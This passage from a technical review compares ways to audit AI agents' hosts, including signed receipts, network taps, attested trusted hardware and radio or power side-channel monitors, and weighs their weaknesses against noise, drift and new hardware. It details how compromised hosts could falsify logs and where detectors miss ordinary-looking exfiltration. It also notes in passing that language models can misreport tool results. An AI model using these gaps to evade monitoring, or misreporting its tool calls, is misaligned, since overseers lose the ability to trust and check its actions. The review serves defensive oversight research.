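Receipts signed by the agent's own software are easier to introduce but serve a different purpose. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that issues exactly one receipt per tool call to catch a language model misreporting what a tool returned. On a compromised host, the attacker could control the software that signs the receipts.

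### Recording everything that crosses the network

A network tap copies traffic as it passes through a cable, whether or not the host reports it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. Like the supply-current studies, the proposal would help inspectors verify an international agreement.

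A device at the tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The data centre's operator keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the data behind them to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data produces the same hashes and reruns the computation. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side can check the device's work without trusting the other's processors.

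The inspector needs to check only a sample. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of the records, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one false record in 1,000, 3,200 checks would find one about 96% of the time, however many records there were in total.

For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the inspector would store at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. The operator's drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and nobody has yet built the device. The scheme also requires that data have no other route out of the building, and the researchers estimate that an operator could still hide some data in a model's outputs.

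A tap on an agent's host would record the attacker's traffic along with the agent's. In the contract example, it would show that data left the machine between the summary and the email, but not the file read that came first. To learn what the attacker sent, an auditor would need the original data or the encryption keys as well as the hashes. A data centre's operator would have to keep these under the agreement, but an attacker on a compromised host might delete them. The auditor would then know that the host had sent unexplained data, and when.

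### Processors that attest to the code they run

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or change, even if an attacker controls the operating system. As a program loads, the hardware records a hash of its code. The hardware can later sign a statement containing this hash, using a key that the manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for. A verifier relies on this signature to identify the code, whereas EMMA infers which code ran from a device's timing and emissions.

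In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw agents to test a way of proving that an agent's developer had run an advertised guardrail, a program that screens the agent's responses. They put the guardrail inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and had the hardware sign a statement containing a hash of the guardrail's code and a hash of the user's request and the response. A user with a copy of the code could then check both hashes. The checks exposed all 210 of the researchers' attempts to alter the guardrail, the signed statement or the response. Working inside the TEE took 34% longer on average, and creating each statement took another tenth of a second.

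The proof covers only which code ran. In the same tests, one guardrail had a valid proof that it had run but caught only 54% of unsafe content. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the verifier must also know what the attested code does. The protection doesn't remove flaws in the program.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally covered a machine's state, and proposes a system to attest that an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. Bodea, Misono and colleagues took another approach in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), putting the agent's log inside the protected area. Their system, Omega, runs agents and their language model on protected processors. An agent can reach its tools only through Omega's own software, which checks each call against a policy and adds it to a log that reveals tampering. The log can cover the tool, the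 order of calls, the arguments and the results, so it comes closer to a complete audit trail than the other methods.

Omega took about 25 seconds to first attest the platform, model and agent, but it can reuse those results. Attesting each request and its result took about 0.2 seconds. Each turn of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than on ordinary virtual machines. However, the prototype lacked the hardware barrier that should separate the agents from the software that keeps the log. Bodea and colleagues also assume that software stays uncompromised once it passes its initial check. Omega is designed to withstand a dishonest cloud provider, but an attacker who took control of the trusted software inside the protected machine could still falsify new log entries.

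Secure processors can also provide evidence of remote calls. Grigor and colleagues tested a relay inside a trusted execution environment that forwards requests and signs what passes through it. The relay lengthened calls by at most 18%, much less than a notary did, but it has to handle the contents unencrypted. They therefore used the relay for their trading agent's public market data and the notary for its calls to the language model.

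According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology found in 2025 that attackers with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from its protected environments, including keys used for attestation. Intel (2025) responded that its technology isn't designed to stop such physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, also lists whoever houses the machine among the parties a user has to trust. Secure processors, like ClawGuard, are therefore poorly suited to defending against an attacker who can reach the equipment. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that closely guarded data centres are less exposed.

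### How emissions compare

The table compares these methods with ClawGuard's radios.

| Evidence | Which tool | Time and order | Arguments and results | Local actions | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VET transcript | Yes | Order, but an old proof may pass as new | Yes, except hidden parts | Not tested | A notary, honest services and a host that produces the proofs |
| Sello receipt | Yes | Yes | Hashes only | No | Services that issue receipts |
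| Network tap | Only with the original data | Yes | Only with the original data | No | Taps on every route out, and stored data |
| Omega's log | Yes | Order | Yes | Yes, inside the protected machine | Secure hardware and uncompromised software inside it |
| ClawGuard's radios | Sometimes | Not tested without timing from the host | No | Yes, if long and distinctive | Reference recordings and a trusted plan |

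A transcript or receipt can establish that an email went to a particular address, which no published radio monitor can do. But it exists only if a notary or service took part, and it is only as trustworthy as their keys. An attacker's extra call may leave no such record, so a complete set of valid transcripts doesn't rule out extra calls.

An auditor can record emissions without cooperation from the host's software or any service. The computer produces them during all its activity, including local work and calls that the attacker hides. But the auditor learns only what kind of activity took place, and often not even that, as ClawGuard's sixteen-skill test showed. Reading a password file also takes much less time than the skills ClawGuard is meant to recognise.

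### The privacy cost of recording emissions

Emissions can also reveal sensitive information. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model. From these alone, they identified which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model had produced with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. They also reconstructed the general meaning of users' prompts, and the reconstructions contained the prompt's sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests.

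The results for prompts probably overstate what an eavesdropper could learn from ordinary conversations. Every prompt asked the model to repeat the sensitive word, so the word also appeared in the output. The method was much less precise with words missing from its training data. It ranked the correct word among the 100 most likely of about 128,000 possibilities in 67% of recordings, but never among the top five. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that recordings from different sessions and changes in processor speed would make a real attack harder.

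They also measured closer to the processor than ClawGuard does and used faster equipment, so their study doesn't show that anyone could read text from ClawGuard's recordings. The risk is greatest when the language model runs on the monitored host. If the model runs in a data centre, the host doesn't perform the calculations that revealed the words, although it may still handle passwords and encryption keys.

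The cryptographic methods can limit what they disclose. VET lets the host hide parts of a transcript, and Sello encrypts each receipt for the owner. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the inspector receives only hashes, but could still recover a short message by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match. They recommend sending at least ten tokens of a model's output at a time to make guessing impractical.

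A radio recording is harder to redact, because nobody can be sure which parts of it reveal a secret. The features ClawGuard extracts probably leave out most of the fine detail, but the raw signal keeps it, and future methods might extract more from that signal than anyone can today. An organisation that archives raw recordings would need to protect them as carefully as the files its agents handle.

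## Whether signatures survive noise, drift and a change of hardware

An auditor records an agent's permitted work first and monitors the host later, so the reference and the new measurements never come from exactly the same conditions. Other programs may be running, the room may be warmer, or the company may have replaced the computer. A signature is useful for an audit only if these changes alter the signal less than switching to a different tool does.

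Few of the monitors described so far were tested against such changes one at a time. Three studies with other aims add evidence from ordinary computers, phones and servers.

Su, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy IAP*, tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which of 36 common applications, such as Chrome, Excel or Photoshop, someone had just opened. They passed the neutral wire of the computer's power line through a ring-shaped current sensor and recorded the sensor's output through another computer's audio socket. A neural network identified each application from the changes in power as the application started up.

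In *Ensuring cross-device portability of electromagnetic side-channel analysis for digital forensics*, Navanesan, Le-Khac and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained on one device would work on another of the same make. They wanted to help investigators learn what a seized device is doing without altering it. They held a small antenna close to the processors of iPhones and of nRF52-DK boards, which represent small connected devices, and used a HackRF One radio, as in ClawGuard.

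In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues connected external meters to a large IBM server and identified which of six scientific benchmark programs it was running. They hoped to help data centres schedule work for times when electricity was cheap or plentiful.

### The published tests side by side

In the table, "recalibrated" means that the researchers refitted the monitor, or corrected its measurements, using recordings made under the new conditions.

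| Study | Device | Kinds of work | Physical units | Time between training and test | Recalibrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMOTE | Small circuit boards | 1 program | 30 of one model | Up to 24 hours | No | No errors on new boards, no loss over a day |
| Köhler and colleagues | Server | 6 programs | 1, no transfer test | Not tested | No | F1 of 0.98, or 0.85 with varying thread counts |
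| Su and colleagues | Laptops and a desktop | 36 applications | 4 listed | Not tested | No | mAP up to 77%, and 1–4% lower on a similar computer |
| Navanesan and colleagues | iPhones and small boards | 10 on the iPhones | Several | Separate occasions | No, then yes | Mostly under 20%, then up to 98% |
| Narimani and colleagues | Microcontroller board | Single instructions | 1 in this test | Not tested | No | 81% on a similar program, 41% on a different one |
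| Gargiulo and Kulp | AI chip | 3 | 1, no transfer test | Not tested | No | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | AI chips (internal counters) | 2 | 9 models | Not tested | No | Over 99% on a model left out of training |
| Kimpson | AI chip | 3 declared | 1, no transfer test | At least a day | No | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Gan and colleagues | Laptop | 3 or 16 skills | 1, no transfer test | Another collection cycle | Corrected per cycle | F1 of 0.89 or 0.15 |
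| Gan and colleagues | Raspberry Pi | 22 attack skills | 1, no transfer test | Another run | No | F1 of 0 |

Su and colleagues report mean average precision (mAP), the area under each application's precision-recall curve, averaged over all the applications. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

Most of the best results come from monitors that had to recognise only a few kinds of work. None of these studies reports a gap of more than a few days between training and test, and none tests a long list of tasks on many units of the same computer model, which a company with a fleet of laptops would need.

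### Other programs, other signals and distance

On a general-purpose computer, the largest source of noise is probably the computer's other work. Rootkit detectors that Pham's group trained on an otherwise idle device wrongly flagged at least 84% of clean recordings once the device became busy. Köhler and colleagues kept other activity to a minimum and left simultaneous programs to future research. They point out that programs running together can interfere, so their combined power draw may not equal the sum of their separate draws. If one tool adds 20 watts on its own and another adds 30, the two together might add only 40, because each spends some time waiting for the same memory. An auditor therefore can't build a reference for a busy computer by adding up recordings of single tools.

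A program's signature also depends on how the program runs. In the first server test, every program used the same number of threads (parallel strands of work), and the F1 was 0.98. In the second test, the number varied and the F1 fell to 0.85. The second test also used differently written versions of the programs, so the thread count may not explain the whole drop. But giving each thread count its own label improved the classifier, which suggests that the varying thread count caused some of the errors. An auditor who did the same would have to record each tool at several thread counts.

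Narimani and colleagues trained a neural network to identify individual instructions from a processor's power draw, using four programs made of randomly chosen instructions, and then tested it on new programs. It was 81% accurate on a fifth random program and 41% accurate on a real one, which encrypted data. Both tests used the same chip and measuring point. The difference was the mix of instructions, which was even in the random programs and uneven in the encryption program. Tools on an agent's host are much larger units than instructions, but the same problem could arise if an auditor recorded a tool's signature on tidy sample files and the agent then used the tool on very different ones.

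Connected equipment adds noise too. On a satellite-navigation receiver, the same researchers found that each change in a serial data line produced a spike in the power recording and disturbed several processor cycles after it. When they compared measuring points, accuracy fell from 91% at the processor's pins to 53% at the board's supply, but some of that drop may come from a change of board. The caption describes a single device, while the main text describes two different boards and gives 93% and 51%.

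A sensor at the wall socket also picks up any other device that shares the socket. Su and colleagues assumed that only the computer was connected, and they expect that an active printer could hide an application's signature completely. They tested random electronic noise by adding it to the recordings afterwards. Light noise made almost no difference, but predictions became unreliable as they increased it, even though the strongest noise had only a hundredth of the signal's power.

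Nearby transmitters and electronics can interfere with radio monitors. REMOTE worked beside an active display and amid ordinary Wi-Fi, but IDEA lost accuracy quickly as artificial noise increased. Gan and colleagues recorded in a normal radio environment but report no tests that deliberately varied it.

ClawGuard also kept its radios about 2 cm from the host, so its performance at other distances is unknown. REMOTE's results at 1 metre, and CAMELIA's at up to 600 feet, are weak evidence that ClawGuard would work from further away. A repeating loop concentrates its signal in a narrow peak, so REMOTE can examine a slice of spectrum about 1 kHz wide, which contains little noise. ClawGuard relies largely on the total power in much wider bands, so it probably picks up far more noise.

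### Drift from one session to the next

Temperature drift is the easiest kind to correct when its effect is simple. REMOTE could correct for a warming clock because every frequency it used changed in the same proportion. ClawGuard's features do not all change in the same way, and subtracting a linear temperature trend improved its results only slightly.

Differences between sessions are harder to correct because they have many possible causes, including the position of the antenna, background signals and whatever the computer did beforehand. Navanesan and colleagues found that a trained model also failed on recordings made from the same device at another time. The failures they found between devices may therefore be due as much to the change of session as to the change of device. ClawGuard's features likewise revealed far more about the collection cycle than about the skill.

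A current probe clipped around a cable avoids only some of these problems. In an exploratory check, Kimpson found that a detector with a reference from a single session flagged far more of the same work on other days than in that session. The full detector, whose reference covered several days, did much better, but the results are not directly comparable because the single-session references were shorter and used a different flagging rule. Kimpson also set the full detector's alarm threshold with recordings from the day after the test, so its reference included days before and after the one it monitored. A monitor in real use would have only past recordings, which may make its task harder.

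The threshold was also based on only two recordings, one of decode and one of an idle chip. Kimpson estimated that it could have varied by chance from 0.545 to 0.641; the test used 0.629. The disguised training that most resembled permitted work scored at least 0.658, so it would have set off the alarm at any threshold in that range. A threshold near the bottom of the range would probably have produced more false alarms, since permitted work scored as high as 0.68.

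None of the studies in the table tested a monitor before and after a software update. The nearest evidence is from Pham's group, whose rootkit detectors mostly raised false alarms when the researchers loaded unfamiliar but legitimate drivers. Köhler and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a preliminary experiment, in which their method distinguished two differently written versions of the same benchmarks with an F1 of 0.88. A program's signature therefore seems to reflect how its code is written as well as what it does, so an update that changes the code could change the signature even if users notice no difference.

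### Why random splits overstate accuracy

Researchers usually test a classifier by setting some recordings aside and training on the rest. If they choose the test recordings at random, these come from the same sessions as the training recordings. The classifier can then score well by recognising the session.

Suppose a team records 100 runs of a compression tool on Monday and 100 runs of a database search on Tuesday. The two tools produce identical signals, but Tuesday is warmer, which raises every reading that day by 2 units.

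| Day | Readings for compression | Readings for search |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9.5 to 10.5 | None recorded |
| Tuesday | None recorded | 11.5 to 12.5 |
| Wednesday | 11.5 to 12.5 | 11.5 to 12.5 |

The team trains a classifier on a random half of the recordings from Monday and Tuesday. The classifier learns to label any reading above 11 as "search", and it labels all 100 remaining recordings correctly. On Wednesday, which is as warm as Tuesday, the team runs each tool equally often. Every reading is above 11, so the classifier labels every recording "search" and is right only half the time.

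The team needed to record both tools on both days, so that the readings for each tool covered the same two ranges. Even a random split would then have given an accuracy of about 50%. Holding out a whole day would not have fixed the test, because without Monday the classifier would have had no examples of compression.

The published studies guard against this in different ways. Gan and colleagues held out whole collection cycles. Köhler and colleagues kept each run entirely in either the training set or the test set. Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole language models, and loaded the model afresh for each of ten runs so that the chip's earlier activity would not affect the recordings. These precautions remove some shortcuts, but separating runs or models does not test the effect of recording on a different day.

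Su and colleagues made 150 recordings of each application, each 40 seconds long with 5 seconds between them, which takes almost two hours per application. If they recorded one application after another, each would have had its own part of the day, as in the example. Recordings from another computer would presumably come from another session, so the small loss of accuracy on similar computers suggests that the time of recording was not the main reason for their results.

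Testing a classifier on whole groups of held-out recordings can still overstate how well it works. Kimpson made 300 recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same chip and probe as the main experiment. A classifier trained on them reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.933 on held-out groups. Despite that score, it labelled every window of permitted prefill in the main experiment's recordings as training. Both the work and the session had changed between the two sets of recordings.

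### Another unit of the same model

Two computers of the same model differ physically. For example, their clocks run at slightly different speeds, which was enough to make EDDIE's approach fail on 13 of the 30 boards in REMOTE's test.

Research on stealing encryption keys has often ignored variation between devices. In a common kind of attack, an attacker studies one device in advance and then targets another, but many published experiments used a single device for both steps. *Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) reports that ignoring this variation can easily make an attack look ten times as efficient as it is, and proposes a formal model of attacks that accounts for it. Stealing a key requires much finer detail than recognising a tool call, so an auditor might lose less accuracy when moving to a new device, but testing an auditing method on only one device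 has the same flaw.

The two studies that tried to recognise larger activities on similar devices disagree:

| Study | Same device | Similar or identical device, without recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | mAP of 70% to 77% on the best laptop, depending on window length | 1–4% lower |
| Navanesan and colleagues | Also failed on recordings from another time | Accuracy under 20% in most cases |

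Guessing among ten activities would be right 10% of the time, so little of what the iPhone models had learned still applied. Training one model on recordings from all the devices did not help, and accuracy stayed below 20%.

The studies may disagree because they measured different signals. Su and colleagues measured the whole computer's current over 5 to 15 seconds, and a program that takes a long time to load will probably do so on any similar laptop. Navanesan and colleagues tuned a radio to the processor's clock and moved the antenna by hand over each device until the signal was strongest. Small differences in the chip or the antenna's position could change what the radio received. ClawGuard looks for patterns that last for seconds, as Su and colleagues did, but uses a radio close to the device, as Navanesan and colleagues did. Gan and colleagues tested only one laptop, so their results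 can't show which comparison is closer.

### A different model

Rahman and Tajdari provide the most detailed evidence on moving from one chip model to another, although they used AI chips' internal counters, which an attacker could falsify. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip to distinguish "training" from "not training" was more than 90% accurate on another data-centre model. Classifiers trained on one consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, which is worse than random guessing.

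Training on eight chip models and testing on the ninth solved the problem, with accuracy above 99% every time. On the laptop chip, accuracy was 100%, compared with 95% after training on the chip's own recordings. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the 95% came from workloads that were missing from the training data, while many of the workloads behind the 100% had probably already been recorded on the other eight chips.

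Su and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary computers. They removed all of a computer's recordings from their database, matched the computer to the most similar one that remained, and used that computer's signatures. This performed only slightly worse than using a computer chosen for its similar configuration. The mAP was about 60% on Windows and 40% on Linux, but they list Linux only on the desktop, so some of that gap may come from the hardware.

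Radio signatures may be harder to transfer from one model of device to another. *Crossed-IoT device portability of Electromagnetic Side Channel Analysis* (2023) identifies multi-core processors as one of the main obstacles for small connected devices. Almost every computer that might host an agent has one. Moving ClawGuard from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi required new frequencies and new training. The results were still close to chance, but there were too few recordings to be conclusive.

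### What recalibration requires

Navanesan and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy through transfer learning. They kept the early layers of the neural network, which extract patterns from the signal, and used recordings from the new device to retrain only the last layer, which turns those patterns into labels such as "taking a photo". Accuracy rose to 98% on the iPhone 13 and 96% on the nRF52-DK, their best results. Apparently the patterns were still useful on the new device, but their connection to the labels had changed.

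This result is promising for an auditor, but retraining needs labelled recordings, so somebody has to run and record each activity on the new device. Navanesan and colleagues also found that models failed on the same device at another time, so a model retrained on one session may need retraining later.

The amount of recording grows with the list of permitted work. At 45 seconds per recording, Su and colleagues' full set of 36 applications takes 67.5 hours for each computer. When they used only half of their training data, the mAP was about 50%. Kimpson's reference took only about 1.4 hours to record, but the monitor had to recognise just three kinds of work.

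On each new host, a defender using ClawGuard would have to survey the radio spectrum for suitable frequencies, then run and record attacks as well as permitted work, because the detector learns from examples of attacks. Gan and colleagues name quick, automatic calibration as their main goal for future research.

Narimani and colleagues developed a method that needs no reference. It looks for sudden changes in power that occur when a program jumps from one part of its code to another. On a simple 8 MHz processor, it found roughly 70% of the jumps in an encryption program and 75% in a hashing program. This produces a fingerprint of the path through the code, which identifies the program only if someone has a known fingerprint to compare it with. The method also required more than three billion measurements per second.

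### Why one-class detection worked on an AI chip and not on a laptop

Kimpson, and separately Gan and colleagues, fitted an isolation forest to data from permitted work only. It detected every episode of hidden training on the AI chip but did little better than chance on the laptop recordings, so the type of detector can't explain the difference. No experiment has isolated the cause, though the two studies suggest one.

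The most likely reason is the variety of permitted work. Suppose each kind of work occupies 4 units of a measurement scale that runs from 0 to 100. Three kinds would cover at most 12% of the scale, so most unfamiliar activity would fall outside them. Sixteen kinds could cover 64%. If drift doubled the width of each, they could cover the whole scale, and an attack would look permitted wherever it fell. Real detectors combine many measurements, which leaves more room between the kinds of work, but Gan and colleagues found that many attacks still fell within the normal range of ordinary skills.

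Kimpson's experiments show how closely a one-class detector depends on what its reference includes. When the reference left out prefill, the detector flagged all of it. With prefill included, it flagged only one window in 170, although those windows were part of the reference. Prefill is limited by the chip's calculating speed and decode by its memory, so they load the chip differently and each needs its own recordings. Anomalies are generally hard to spot when permitted behaviour is open-ended, and Kimpson cites a 2010 paper by Sommer and Paxson on network security for this point. Compulsory declarations can remove that difficulty for AI chips, but not for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

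The forbidden work also differed. Training a model includes steps that inference never performs, so it produces a signal that permitted work does not. An attack on an agent may consist of ordinary actions, such as reading a file and sending it over the network. ClawGuard's supervised detector could recognise many known attacks from the same kind of features, so the signal probably did contain some information about them, but the attacks were not unusual enough to detect without training examples. This argument is weaker if the supervised detector was partly recognising recording sessions rather than attacks.

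Finally, the sensors differed. Kimpson's probe measured the current in one chip's supply cable, whereas ClawGuard's radios picked up emissions from a whole laptop and its surroundings, which changed a lot between cycles. A detector that has to accept all those changes as normal is more likely to miss an attack.

The published results don't show how much each difference contributed. Kimpson did not test a longer list of permitted work, and Gan and colleagues report one-class results for their combined recordings but not for a small set of skills. It is therefore unknown how many tools can be permitted on an agent's host before such a detector stops working.
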